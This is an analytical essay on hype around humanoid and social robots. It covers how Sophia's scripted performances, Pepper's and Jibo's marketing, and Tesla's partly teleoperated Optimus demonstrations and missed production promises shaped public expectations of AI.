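For a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI, believing that it will never arrive could indeed be a worse mistake than believing that it already exists. But the second belief is not much better, because a minister who holds it has little reason to prepare. Goertzel came close to making this point in 2020, when he told Fridman that he would probably have been annoyed by Sophia if he had not known Hanson, because researchers were trying to raise money to build AGI and people would think it was "already there and already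 works". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the misconception helped, unless it mainly helped Hanson Robotics.

The biggest problem is that Goertzel compared only two beliefs, both of which he thought false. He could have promoted what he believed, that AGI did not exist yet and might be five to ten years away. He did say this to journalists who asked, and he published an article explaining Sophia's three control systems, but far more people saw the robot than read the article.

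### Hanson's "aspirational fiction"

As a teenager, Hanson read *VALIS*, a Philip K. Dick novel in which a small girl named Sophia embodies holy wisdom, and decided that his purpose was to create a compassionate machine. His own case for Sophia had less to do with forecasts than with his worry that people will develop powerful AI without compassion. He thinks friendly, humanlike robots could help prevent this. Goertzel shares this view, and told Fridman that AI systems might learn human values by doing kind things alongside people, much as children do.

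In a 2018 meeting that Riccio quotes, Hanson argued that a Sophia limited to what robots could already do would fail to "deliver the truth". He wanted the character to represent what developers hope robots will become, which would give them something to aim for. He described the robot as "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction". Riccio defends this by comparison with theatre, where audiences do not ask whether an actor really feels grief, and thinks that judging Sophia by the standards of the best AI misses the point.

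This is a respectable argument for a work of art, and many people did respond to Sophia as one. Giulio Di Sturco, who photographed the robot for National Geographic, knew it was a machine and still felt "kind of a connection" when it smiled at him. But unlike theatre audiences, Sophia's audiences often did not know that someone had written the lines, and some of the lines, like the one about searching the web, would have led them to believe otherwise.

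Hanson Robotics' web page *Sophia* describes the robot as both a "human-crafted science fiction character" and a platform for research. The same page states that Sophia is the world's first robot citizen, without indicating whether this is part of the fiction. In a companion text written in the robot's voice, the company calls Sophia partly fiction and partly "real science", and suggests that many of its "wildest fictional dreams" may soon come true.

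Others who marketed Sophia tended to drop the fictional label. A speakers' agency, London Speaker Bureau, advertises that Sophia "possesses superhuman intelligence". Hanson Robotics did not always discourage such claims. It reposted a magazine article, *Meet Sophia* (Yakowicz), whose full headline says that the robot "Looks, Thinks, and Talks Like a Human".

### The dispute with Bryson and LeCun

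Joanna Bryson, who studied AI ethics at the University of Bath, objected to the Saudi announcement within days. "It's obviously bullshit," she said in The Verge's *Pretending to give a robot citizenship helps no one* (2017). She argued that citizenship is supposed to make people equals, but the robot was a "supposed equal you can turn on and off". She asked how it would affect people to think they could buy a citizen.

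The comparison with human residents of Saudi Arabia made her point more concrete. The World described a Saudi woman whose four-year-old had no citizenship because the child's father was Lebanese. Foreign workers could not become citizens no matter how long they stayed.

Goertzel disagreed with Bryson, telling The Verge that in Saudi Arabia, granting rights to a robot seemed to go along with expanding human rights, such as letting women drive. But a ceremony that coincided with some reforms is very weak evidence that robot citizenship benefits people. He gave a better reply in Quartz, where he said Sophia could start a useful conversation about how intelligent a robot would have to be to become a citizen, if Sophia is not intelligent enough. That is a good question, but people cannot discuss it sensibly if they have the wrong idea of how intelligent Sophia is.

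Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, criticized Sophia on Twitter on 4 January 2018, after Business Insider published an interview with the robot. He wrote that Sophia was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic", suggested the name "Potemkin AI", and accused Business Insider of being "complicit in this scam". Three days later Sophia's account replied with a tweet that included the sentence "I do not pretend to be who I am not". GearBrain's *Sophia the robot is a scam and a 'bulls\*\*t puppet'* quotes part of the tweet.

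A person had written that tweet, as LeCun pointed out. In a Facebook post that The Daily Dot quotes at length, he blamed "the (human) puppeteers behind Sophia" and wrote that the robot had no feelings, no opinions and "zero understanding of what it says". He was bothered that many commenters seemed to believe otherwise. The Verge's *Facebook's head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* cites a Twitter user who asked whether the robot or someone at the company wrote its tweets and, when another user scoffed, said they honestly had no idea. One user doesn't show how common the belief was, but Goertzel himself thought it was very common.

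In June 2018, at a conference in London, Sophia delivered a longer reply to its critics, written by Riccio. The speech described the robot as a prototype and each of its public interactions as an experiment. Riccio lists it in his own references as "Sophia responds to Yann LeCun".

Goertzel answered LeCun in his own name. Ghosh reports in *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* that Goertzel said he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. He accused LeCun of a double standard for treating his own kind of narrow AI as real and Sophia's as fake, when nothing at Facebook or Google was AGI either. He also attributed the hostility to jealousy, and said a company that used machine learning to spread Russian propaganda was in no position to criticise a lovable robot.

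The double-standard reply is partly right, because Sophia's face tracking and speech recognition were real AI, if not very advanced, and "prestidigitation" was an unfair description of them. But LeCun's main complaint was that people were being fooled about what the robot understood, and neither jealousy nor Facebook's wrongdoing was relevant to that.

Goertzel's claim about his own record is literally true, since he told both Quartz and The Verge that Sophia was not an AGI. But he was less careful about what he implied. The British Council quotes him as writing that Sophia was "smarter than humans in some ways", which is true of any machine that outperforms people at one task, including a pocket calculator. According to Gill's report for the news network Cheddar, he also predicted that Sophia would reach a human level of advancement in roughly five to ten years. That prediction applied a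 forecast about the whole field to one robot, most of whose lines came from writers.

### Whether an explanation would have helped

By 2020 Goertzel had added the defence that honesty made little difference. He told Fridman that he had pushed Hanson Robotics to be more open about how Sophia worked. Hanson had not objected, but predicted that people could hear exactly how it worked and "they won't care", because they wanted to be drawn into the illusion. Goertzel came to agree, saying that even after an explanation from the stage, people who talked to the robot credited it with more agency and consciousness than it had.

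Goertzel also told a story about an earlier Hanson robot, a likeness of Philip K. Dick. In Austin, Texas, the team let people talk to it without telling them that a colleague was controlling it from a keyboard in the next room. When the team later introduced them to the colleague, they still insisted that they had been talking to Dick, and that his spirit had been animating the man. This is only an anecdote, since Goertzel gave no numbers and some of the people may have been playing along.

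Goertzel thought developers should keep fooling people who want to be fooled, provided the purpose was good. In his example, a feverish patient might take comfort from a nursing robot with a kind face, even after someone had explained that it did not fully understand. He contrasted this with a door-to-door sales robot that used its human looks to cheat people. Most of Sophia's work fell between these two cases, at corporate events and in advertisements, where the illusion mainly benefited the company and its clients.

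Hanson's prediction doesn't clearly help Hanson's case either. If explanations do little to correct the impression that a humanlike robot makes, developers have less of an excuse for strengthening that impression by giving the robot scripted observations and an invented childhood.

Knowing how a robot works did not fully protect Goertzel from being fooled by one. In *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* (Metz, 2022), he describes playing in a band with Desdemona, a later robot that he had helped create. When the robot came in with a well-timed response, he believed for a few minutes that it was sentient. Then he stopped playing, thought about what had happened, and realised that the idea was nonsense.

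## Pepper and Jibo: social robots after they were sold

Buyers of Pepper and Jibo, two social robots announced in the summer of 2014, had them at home or at work for months or years. Unlike Sophia's audiences, who usually saw the robot for a few minutes, they could check daily whether the robot did what its maker had promised. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group behind Pepper, stopped making it in 2020, and Jibo's American maker sold its assets in 2018, about a year after the robot went on general sale. Hype contributed to both failures, but price, boredom and a rival product from Amazon were also major causes.

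### What "reading emotions" meant

Pepper is a humanoid 1.2 metres tall that moves on wheels and has a tablet on its chest. SoftBank (2014) and its French subsidiary Aldebaran unveiled it on 5 June 2014 as "the world's first personal robot that reads emotions". The company promised that people could talk to it naturally, "just like they would with friends and family". When sales began a year later, SoftBank (2015) announced that Pepper had "evolved to have emotions" as well. Its developers had modelled these on human hormones, and the robot would be at ease around people it knew, happy when someone praised it and scared when the lights went down.

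In practice, the robot's software sorted people into a few categories. Maxtronics' *ALMood*, a page of the developer manual, describes a program that updated its estimate of a person's mood once a second. It used the person's head angle, gaze, smile, tone of voice and the meaning of their words, and classed their expression as neutral, happy, angry or sad. From this it estimated whether their mood was positive or negative and how much attention they were paying to the robot, and gave each estimate a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the manual's sample program, the robot tells a joke, monitors the listener for three seconds and labels the reaction positive, neutral or negative.

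This is real machine perception, and it is enough for the robot to decide whether to tell another joke. But a polite smile would probably count as a positive reaction, and "negative" covers grief, boredom and physical pain. The manual also warns that confidence will be low if the robot cannot see the face properly, which is likely in a busy shop.

Pepper's own emotions were simpler still. Maxtronics' *ALRobotMood* defines them with two numbers. Pleasure can be −1, 0 or 1 and excitement can be 0 or 1, which allows six emotional states. One input is the battery, and a sufficient charge makes pleasure positive. Few buyers who read that Pepper had emotions would have pictured this. However, the manual covers version 2.8 of the software. The robots that SoftBank sold to Japanese households in 2015 used an emotion engine from another of its subsidiaries, which may have been more elaborate. That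 engine doesn't seem to have worked well. *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions* (Hyuga and Alpeyev, 2021) reports that engineers found the robot switched between emotional states too quickly and unnaturally.

### Pepper at home and at work

The first 1,000 robots sold out in one minute, as SoftBank (2015) announced two weeks later. The advertised price of 198,000 yen, a little under $2,000, was misleading, because customers needed a monthly plan to use the robot's apps. The plan cost 14,800 yen a month for 36 months, and insurance cost another 9,800 yen a month. Someone who took both would pay

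198,000 + 36 × (14,800 + 9,800) = 1,083,600 yen,

about five and a half times the advertised price.

Tsutsumu Ishikawa, a technology journalist, wanted a Pepper as soon as he saw SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, describe a future in which people lived with one. He told The Wall Street Journal (*Humanoid Robot Keeps Getting Fired From His Jobs*, 2021) that his robot could not recognise his family or carry on a proper conversation. It was supposed to remember the family even after a breakdown, but it came back from a repair and greeted him with "Nice to meet you!" He returned it in 2018, having spent at least $9,000 over three years.

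Businesses could rent Pepper from $550 a month, and some had complaints. One company programmed it to chant Buddhist scriptures at funerals but gave up because the robot kept breaking down in rehearsal. Mizuho, a large bank, gave Pepper an employee card in 2015 and stationed it in a lobby to recommend financial products. By 2021 the robot was gone, and the bank would not say why. A nursing-home operator near Tokyo rented three Peppers to lead singing and exercises. The residents were excited at first, but an executive said "they lost interest sooner than expected". The robots could lead only a few exercises and sometimes stopped in the middle of a session.

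News reports differ on when production ended. In June 2021 a SoftBank spokeswoman told AFP that the company was halting output, according to ABS-CBN's *Japan's SoftBank suspends production of chatty robot Pepper*, which reads as if the decision were new. Hyuga and Alpeyev, who also cite a SoftBank spokeswoman, date the halt to August 2020. Reuters, which had three sources and internal documents, also placed it in 2020, so the August date is probably right. The usual figure for total production, 27,000 robots, is much less certain. The Reuters story, carried by Taipei Times as *Softbank ceases Pepper production, cutting jobs*, attributes it to one unnamed source, and SoftBank does not publish a number.

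SoftBank said it had stopped making Pepper because unsold robots had piled up and a rental business does not need many new units. That reasonably explains the timing, but the surplus also shows that demand fell short of SoftBank's hopes. In 2018 the company had introduced Whiz, a more practical robot that cleans floors. SoftBank executives recalled that when Pepper first appeared, people often asked whether it could vacuum.

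### Jibo's video and the robot that arrived

Jibo was a tabletop robot about 28 centimetres tall, with a swivelling body, a screen for a face and no arms or wheels. Cynthia Breazeal, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor and a pioneer of social robotics, started a crowdfunding campaign for it in July 2014. The Robot Report quoted her as asking in the promotional video, "What if technology treated you like a human being?" The video showed Jibo as a bachelor's "wingman", a child's teacher and friend, and an adult's assistant, according to *Social Robot Stuck in Traffic*, from Harvard's D3.

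The campaign had a target of $100,000. Its web page, *JIBO, The World's First Social Robot for the Home* (Breazeal, 2014), gives the final total as $3,663,105 from 7,312 backers. Fortune (2014) put the company's venture capital at $5.59 million in August 2014, and *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019) gives a total of $73 million, about 20 times what the backers paid.

On the web page, Breazeal answered a listed question about whether Jibo was too good to be true by saying that "not everything in the video will necessarily be there at launch". She added that everything in it would eventually be possible, partly thanks to outside developers. So the company was taking orders based on abilities that would depend on programs nobody had written yet. The page also promised developers the software kit they needed before their robots shipped. When the finished robot came out, SlashGear's *Jibo Review*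 listed among its drawbacks that there would be no kit until 2018.

Jibo was also two years late. *Jibo Social Robot Won't Ship in 2016* (Crowe, 2016) lists the dates the company missed: September 2015 for the earliest backers, then October 2016, then November 2016. The last delay followed a trial in people's homes, which chief executive Steve Chambers described in a candid letter to backers. He wrote that some Wi-Fi set-ups made Jibo crash and that slow responses spoiled conversations. Users often didn't know what they could say to the robot, and it gave them no useful help. He also wrote that every tester had enjoyed Jibo's looks and manner, and that several households were sad to give it back after about two weeks.

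Backers began receiving their Jibo robots in September 2017, and the public could buy one for $899, up from $749 for an earlier pre-order. The Robot Report's *Jibo social robot on sale for $899* (2017) describes a machine that gave the weather, looked up recipes, told jokes and answered trivia questions, much like other voice assistants but with more personality. Time magazine named Jibo one of the best inventions of 2017 and thought it seemed "downright human" beside smart speakers, as Nelson (2018) reports. SlashGear gave it 7 out of 10, finding it far more personable than Amazon's Echo speaker but expensive and more limited. About half a year after Jibo went on general sale, a reviewer for iMore (2018) wrote that people quickly came to love it, but that this love "ebbs a little bit" with each failed exchange.

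Jibo depended on its maker's servers. After an investment firm acquired the company's assets in late 2018, the robot delivered a farewell message to its owners saying that the servers would be turned off.

### What people expected when they met Pepper

Journalists tend to find the angriest and the fondest owners. Field studies include more ordinary encounters, though most of these studies are short and few measured what people expected beforehand.

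Kaipainen and colleagues (2018), in *Nice surprise, more present than a machine*, put a Pepper in a city's customer service office for two days and recorded 44 sessions involving 89 people. Disappointment was rare, and most visitors seemed content with what the researchers called a "tablet with a human touch". The researchers had left out speech recognition, the most likely cause of disappointment, because Pepper heard and understood poorly in noisy places. Visitors instead pressed buttons on the tablet, mostly to play a quiz drawn from 15 prepared questions. Even so, one elderly man said the robot's brain was "wiser than a human's". The study probably overstates how happy the public was, because the researchers didn't interview the many customers who walked briskly past without looking at the robot.

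In Turin, a Pepper stood in a shop window where passers-by could scan a code with their phones to make it dance or pose for a selfie. Bertel, Gena and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioural analysis of interaction between individuals and a robot in the window*, made 183 observations covering 379 people. In about half of the observations someone greeted the robot, and in 58% people only glanced at it. In another 31% they wanted to interact but could not work out how. Some waved to get the attention of the robot, which seems to look at people, but the operators had switched off the cameras in its eyes to protect privacy. SoftBank had advertised Pepper on its ability to talk and to read faces, but the service office did without its conversation, and in the shop window it could not see.

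People who did talk to Pepper were disappointed mainly by the conversation. For *Older adults' communication with an interactive humanoid robot* (2024), Strutz, Perotti and colleagues invited 21 people with an average age of almost 75 to play games with a Pepper in Berlin. Seven said they had expected a real dialogue, but only four felt they had had one, and 15 felt they had not. People were most impressed by Pepper's gestures, which pleasantly surprised many of them but are easy to script and reveal little about AI. The researchers asked about expectations only after the meeting, so hindsight may have affected the answers, and restricted internet access may have made the robot's speech worse than usual.

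The evidence from a longer trial in a Finnish shopping mall is similar. Mary Ellen Foster, who coordinated the project, says in CORDIS's *Humanoid robots could help reboot the shopping mall experience* that people expect more conversation from such robots and "are often disappointed". She had a reason to stress the problem, because she was presenting her own improved software for Pepper. Her team ran that software for 14 weeks, and people responded broadly positively despite its technical limits.

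Contact sometimes raises people's opinion of a robot. Rossi, Holthaus and colleagues (2018), in *Getting to know Pepper*, asked secondary school pupils how much they trusted Pepper after watching a video, after meeting it and after programming it, and trust rose each time. *Socially assistive robotics and older family caregivers of young adults*, a small pilot study, found that Pepper seemed to exceed caregivers' expectations, but cautions that novelty might explain some of their enthusiasm.

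### How much of the disappointment came from promotion

Ishikawa's complaints are the clearest case. SoftBank had promised that Pepper would converse naturally and be at ease with people it knew, but his could neither converse nor recognise his family. A lower price would have made this less painful, but the robot still would not have done what its maker said it would.

The Berlin participants are harder to classify. Some traced their expectations to films, television or books, and one said that a book he was reading had raised his hopes too high. The robot's shape probably raises expectations too. Takayuki Furuta, a Japanese roboticist who had no part in developing Pepper, told The Wall Street Journal that people expect human intelligence from anything with a human shape. SoftBank chose the shape, so it is partly responsible even for hopes that its advertisements did not create.

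The nursing-home residents had not bought anything, and they got the singing and exercises that the operator had rented the robots for. They still got bored because of the novelty effect, in which interest in a new thing fades as people get used to it. Honest advertising would not have prevented this, although a larger stock of exercises might have delayed it. A two-day study cannot detect the effect. Kaipainen and colleagues suggest that novelty might last longer in a place that most people visit only a few times a year. This is plausible, and it would make the robots much better suited to a city office than to a living room.

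Competition probably hurt Jibo more than exaggeration did. Amazon announced the Echo two months after the campaign, when Jibo was still three years from delivery. By 2017 smart speakers were cheap, common and able to do far more than Jibo, according to a Wired essay excerpted in Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*. A modestly advertised Jibo would have faced the same rivals at the same price. But the video had also promised a companion, and Jibo came closer to being one. The essayist, who worked from home, was comforted when the robot asked at lunchtime how he was doing.

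Other people object to social robots for reasons that improving the robots would not address. For *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* (2026), Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues interviewed 116 older people and caregivers in Switzerland about using Pepper in elder care. Many rejected the idea, often because they considered very old people too old for it or feared that robots would replace human care. The interviewers had shown them only pictures and a video, so they were not reacting to a disappointing experience with the robot.

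### The case that the robots were useful

SoftBank's spokeswoman, Ai Kitamura, told The Wall Street Journal that Pepper was still doing good work as a teacher and in hospitals, where it took temperatures. Pepper also greeted Covid patients in hotels where staff had to keep their distance. In the Netherlands, 14 care organisations used Zora, a smaller humanoid based on Aldebaran's Nao, for entertainment and exercise. Huisman and Kort followed them for two years and found that staff used the robot despite nuisances such as its start-up time (*Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes*, 2019).

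Some of Jibo's owners made a stronger case for it than its maker had. Kenneth Williams had just lost his job when his Jibo arrived. He told The Verge, in *They welcomed a robot into their family, now they're mourning its death*, that he talked to it every day for the year he was out of work.

These benefits are real, and the robots were not useless. But greeting guests, leading exercises and asking trivia questions require little understanding of people, so success at them does not support the claim that Pepper could converse like a friend. According to The Robot Report, Breazeal had dismissed "niche robots that only vacuum" while promoting Jibo, but Pepper also ended up in niche roles.

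### Companion robots with language models

Conversation was the promised ability that Pepper most clearly lacked, and AI has since become very good at it. The Wall Street Journal published its account of Pepper's failures in July 2021, 16 months before the release of ChatGPT. A reader who took Pepper as a measure of AI would have concluded that machines able to hold a conversation were a long way off. The robot's failures were good evidence about the speech software in a 2015 product, but not about what researchers were close to achieving.

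A companion robot with a modern language model can answer open questions and respond to what someone has just said, abilities the Berlin participants missed. It is less clear whether this has changed owners' complaints. Wangmo and colleagues published their study in May 2026, but their interviews were about Pepper and took place between 2021 and 2023. In *What Drives You to Interact?*, Koike, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) spent two days watching shoppers talk to a fully autonomous robot in a mall, and classed some exchanges as smooth and others as awkward or messy. Conversations of a few minutes don't show what such a robot is like after a year at home.

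Several of the old complaints have little to do with how well a robot talks. A language model does not make the motors cheaper or stop people getting bored. If the model runs on a remote server, the robot may still respond slowly over a poor connection, and it would lose its ability to speak if the company closed, as happened to Jibo.

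## Tesla's Optimus: demonstrations and missed dates

Tesla announced a humanoid robot at its AI Day event in August 2021, before it had one to show. A performer in a white robot suit danced on stage, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, then promised that the real robot was coming. The dancer was obviously human, but Tesla's later demonstrations were harder to interpret because they used a real robot while people out of sight controlled some of its behaviour.

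By December 2026 Tesla had still not delivered its Optimus robot to any outside customer. Owners of Pepper and Jibo could compare the robot at home with its advertising, but anyone who wants to know what Optimus can do has to rely on Tesla's own demonstrations, Musk's statements to investors and what insiders tell journalists.

Tesla showed a first prototype in 2022. *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报, reports that the prototype could manage only basic walking and simple grasping. Videos of the second version folding clothes then drew a lot of attention, but it later emerged that a person had been helping remotely in some of the footage.

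### The "We, Robot" event

On 10 October 2024 Tesla hosted investors, analysts and fans at a film studio lot near Los Angeles for an event called "We, Robot". The event was mainly to launch the Cybercab, a driverless taxi, but many guests remembered the robots best. For the first time, people outside the company could interact with Optimus, which poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. Musk told the crowd that it could teach, babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn. "Whatever you can think of, it will do," he said. He also said it would eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000.

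Days later, people familiar with the event told Bloomberg that Tesla employees stationed elsewhere had overseen many of these interactions. The robots had used AI to walk without outside control. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*, which carries the Bloomberg story, doesn't explain exactly how the operators and the software divided the rest of the work. But the operators were there to help with the kind of behaviour that made the robots seem intelligent, such as chatting with a guest. So the party was good evidence about the robot's walking and hands, but very poor evidence that its software could understand people.

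In a video that a guest appears to have filmed, an Optimus tending the bar says, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." Musk did not mention the human assistance in his remarks on the webcast, so the much larger audience at home had no way to find out by asking, as guests at the bar could.

Milan Kovac, an engineer on the project, wrote on X the following week that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", as Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* reports. His "of course" implies that everyone knew, but Gene Munster, who manages a technology investment firm, said the event had "fooled" him, and Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, came away thinking the robot was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had assumed. Both men study companies like Tesla for a living, and if Munster could not tell, a casual viewer probably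 couldn't either. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley described the event most accurately once the facts were out, calling it "more a demonstration of degrees of freedom and agility", meaning that it showed what the robot's body could do.

Bloomberg's source said that Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to get the software ready. This explains why the robots had human operators, but not why Musk didn't mention them on the webcast.

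### A reply video, kung fu and a fall

Tesla answered the controversy that Thursday with a new video of Optimus walking around one of its buildings. In captions, Tesla said the robot could now "explore unseen spaces autonomously", avoiding people and obstacles with neural networks running on its own computer, and could pick up heavy loads. This may well be true, and finding a way through an unfamiliar building is a real achievement. But Bloomberg's sources had already said that the robots walked by themselves. The video could not settle the doubts about conversation and skilled use of the hands.

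In October 2025 Musk replied to a post showing Optimus practising martial arts, writing that the movements were "AI, not tele-operated". He later told investors that nobody had been controlling the robot when it did kung fu with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere, and that many people had walked past thinking it was a person. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports these statements alongside the earlier use of human operators.

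Even if Musk was right that the routine was "AI, not tele-operated", engineers may still have choreographed the kicks and used a neural network only for balance. The routine is some evidence of good control software, but very little evidence that Optimus could clear a table.

In December 2025, at a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized", an Optimus was handing out bottles of water when it knocked some off the table. It raised both hands to its head, as if taking something off, and fell backwards. Many people who saw the video thought a remote operator had removed a headset and the robot had copied the movement. Tesla didn't respond to Fortune's questions, and nobody outside the company has established what happened.

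Teleoperation seems the most likely explanation. Dropping bottles wouldn't itself lead a robot to reach for its forehead, and Tesla had used operators in public before. The software may instead have learned the gesture, because Tesla had also trained its robots on recordings of workers wearing headsets. That seems less likely, but a video can't rule it out. Tesla could easily have clarified this, and the event's name gave it a strong reason to do so if the robot was acting autonomously.

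### What Musk promised and when

Demonstrations are hard to score, whereas a number with a date is easy. The table lists the main promises in order.

| Promise | Made | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 or so robots working in Tesla's factories | June 2024 | 2025 | Missed |
| About 10,000 robots built, which Musk himself thought unlikely; he expected several thousand | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, with no evidence of even hundreds |
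| Those several thousand robots "doing useful things" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| First sales to other companies, a "very rough guess" | January 2025 | Second half of 2026 | Now expected around the end of 2027 |
| Unveiling of the third version, V3 | January 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | Eight months late, with no new date |
| Start of production | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Met by the third quarter |
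| A video of tasks that nobody programmed in advance | October 2026 | About 21 December 2026 | Not yet due; apparently not released |

Tesla's promises for Optimus in 2025 failed by a wide margin. In January 2025 Musk told investors he was "confident" that several thousand robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year. Twelve months later he told them, "It's not in usage in our factories in a material way." Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing 'useful work' at Tesla* (2026) puts the number of useful robots at zero. This slightly overstates Musk's admission, because he also said Optimus had done some basic tasks in the factory, mainly so that it could learn. Electrek also sees a contradiction with Tesla's June 2024 claim that two robots were working autonomously in a factory, but two robots on trial would hardly count as material use.

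Electrek's better point is that Musk was forecasting what his own company would do in its own buildings within eleven months, rather than when some distant technology would arrive. Few people could have been better informed. He hedged about the 10,000 figure, but not about the robots being useful. *5 Tesla takeaways as shares 'become completely divorced from the fundamentals'* (Mathews, 2025) includes his remark that Tesla would "probably not" reach 10,000, and it is unfair to quote the number without that remark.

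The delay can be measured in months for only some of these promises. The date for sales to other companies moved from the second half of 2026 to around the end of 2027, a delay of 12 to 18 months. In October 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported the new date as a fresh delay. But Musk had already said at Davos in January 2026 that Tesla would begin selling the robot by the end of 2027, according to *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI* (Mathews, 2026). The whole delay therefore arose between January 2025 and January 2026, when the date slipped at least as fast as time passed. It has hardly moved in the eleven months since.

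A rough figure is also possible for the number of robots built. Tesla was making several hundred a week by August 2026. Suppose that means 300, and that production has continued at that rate since the start of the month. Tesla would then have built

300 × 10 = 3,000 robots

by about 10 October 2026, which makes "several thousand" a little over nine months late. Useful work is a different matter, because most of those robots have no job. That promise is already more than eleven months late, and no comparable date has replaced it.

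Musk's production forecasts became much more accurate in 2026. That January he warned that early output would be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts 'agonizingly slow' Cybercab and Optimus rollout*), and he told investors not to expect significant volume until about the end of the year. Tesla arguably beat that forecast. According to the same article, Musk had wanted Tesla to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by December 2017, and it reached that rate in the summer of 2018, about half a year late. This suggests that when Tesla misses a date, it often still reaches the target later, at least in manufacturing.

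### The robot in December 2026

In early May 2026, Tesla stopped making two of its car models and turned their production line in Fremont, California, over to Optimus. Tesla could have attracted attention for less money, so Musk probably believes most of what he says about the robot, but that doesn't make his dates any more reliable.

The best account of the new line's output comes from The Information, a technology news site, as relayed in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and managers hoped for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla keeps most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories work in tightly controlled areas under supervision, and engineers have programmed them for specific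 tasks.

That last detail fits badly with Tesla's claim in July that Optimus would be the first humanoid robot to learn to work without being programmed, as reported in PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). The claim was about the future, so the factory robots don't strictly contradict it. The word "first" is doubtful in any case, because Figure's humanoids also learn from recordings of people.

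Tesla has disclosed little about Optimus production. In its third-quarter report, quoted in the Chinese business news report *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), the company said that the robots leaving the Fremont line were the first it had built to production quality, and that its current manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. Yet the company's report gives no figures for output, orders or revenue, and the entry for Optimus in its list of production capacities is blank, as 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. According to The Information, the robots on the line are not the version Tesla means to sell, which still has to pass stricter durability tests.

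Musk acknowledged to investors in October that the obstacles included the AI, the mechanical design and reliability, including making sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month. An engineer on the call singled out the hand and its custom gears. Musk agreed, and explained that the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also withstand constant rubbing, and that a robot's skin cannot heal. The Information had already reported that the hands were fragile.

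The AI problem is mostly a shortage of training data. Millions of Tesla's cars collect driving data, but no comparable fleet of robots exists. Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls the Optimus Academy. They would start from data about how people do a task, then improve by trial and error in simulation and in the real world. At 300 a week, building the first 10,000 would take about 33 weeks. Much of the early production is therefore meant for teaching robots to generalise, so the number built is a poor measure of how many can do a job.

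At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he also thought Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year. Tesla intends to begin with industrial customers, and Musk had said in October not to expect large sales in 2027, so the two dates are compatible only if very few robots go to homes at first.

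Outsiders could learn more from the promised video than from any of this. In October Musk said that Tesla would release it in a month or two, that it would show Optimus doing things nobody had programmed in advance, and that viewers would be able to believe what they saw. He complained that many impressive humanoid demonstrations run scripted routines that would fail in the real world. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to some of Tesla's own demonstrations. In mid-November he described the video again, as an "authentic" demonstration with no hidden operator and no ideal surroundings, but said it would be out within two months. The latest release date had therefore slipped by about four weeks, from around 21 December to the middle of January.

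The video does not seem to have come out by 5 December. Tesla had also planned to show V3 live at an industry summit in California on 1 and 2 December. On 5 December, however, *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026), a brief item on the Chinese financial site 中财网, still described the robot's unveiling as eight months late and without a date. A success rate on tasks chosen by an outsider would be better evidence than any such video.

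### Should people extrapolate from the suit?

At "We, Robot", Musk answered sceptics by saying that Tesla had started with a person in a robot suit and had improved dramatically every year, so anyone who extrapolated would expect something spectacular. The argument has some merit. Critics often judge a prototype as though it were the finished product, and Tesla took only three years to go from having no robot to having one that walks through a crowd.

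Progress is hard to extrapolate from Tesla's demonstrations because they didn't test the same ability each time. The man in a suit can't serve as a baseline, since he has no success rate or speed that engineers could compare with a later robot's, and any working machine looks like enormous progress compared with nothing. The later demonstrations went from a weak walk in 2022 to serving drinks in 2024 and kung fu in 2025. Serving drinks is the least useful of these for Musk's purposes because human operators contributed to it, so comparing it with the man in the suit partly means comparing two human performances.

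The argument works best for walking. Optimus went from a shaky prototype to walking among guests in two years, apparently under its own control, and someone who extrapolated from that would have been right to expect the kung fu. The evidence available in October 2024 was a poorer guide to useful work. Musk extrapolated and expected thousands of useful robots by the end of 2025, but none were in material use by then.

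Production offers a cleaner check, since a robot leaving a factory is easy to count. Output grew about tenfold between the second quarter and August 2026. If it continued to grow tenfold every three months from 300 a week, it would reach Tesla's target of 20,000 a week after

3 × log₁₀(20,000 / 300) ≈ 5.5 months,

or around the end of January 2027. In October Musk said that this would take at least another year. He was sensibly refusing to extrapolate, because he knew that the design was still changing and that the slowest supplier of some 10,000 parts would limit the whole line. People watching the robots have no such knowledge of what limits their software, and so have even less reason to continue the curve.

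Measured progress elsewhere in robotics, such as π0.7's results on unseen tasks, is a better basis for optimism. Those results suggest that robots are learning to generalise, but they don't show how far Optimus has got, because Tesla has not published anything similar.

### Tesla's value and the link to AGI

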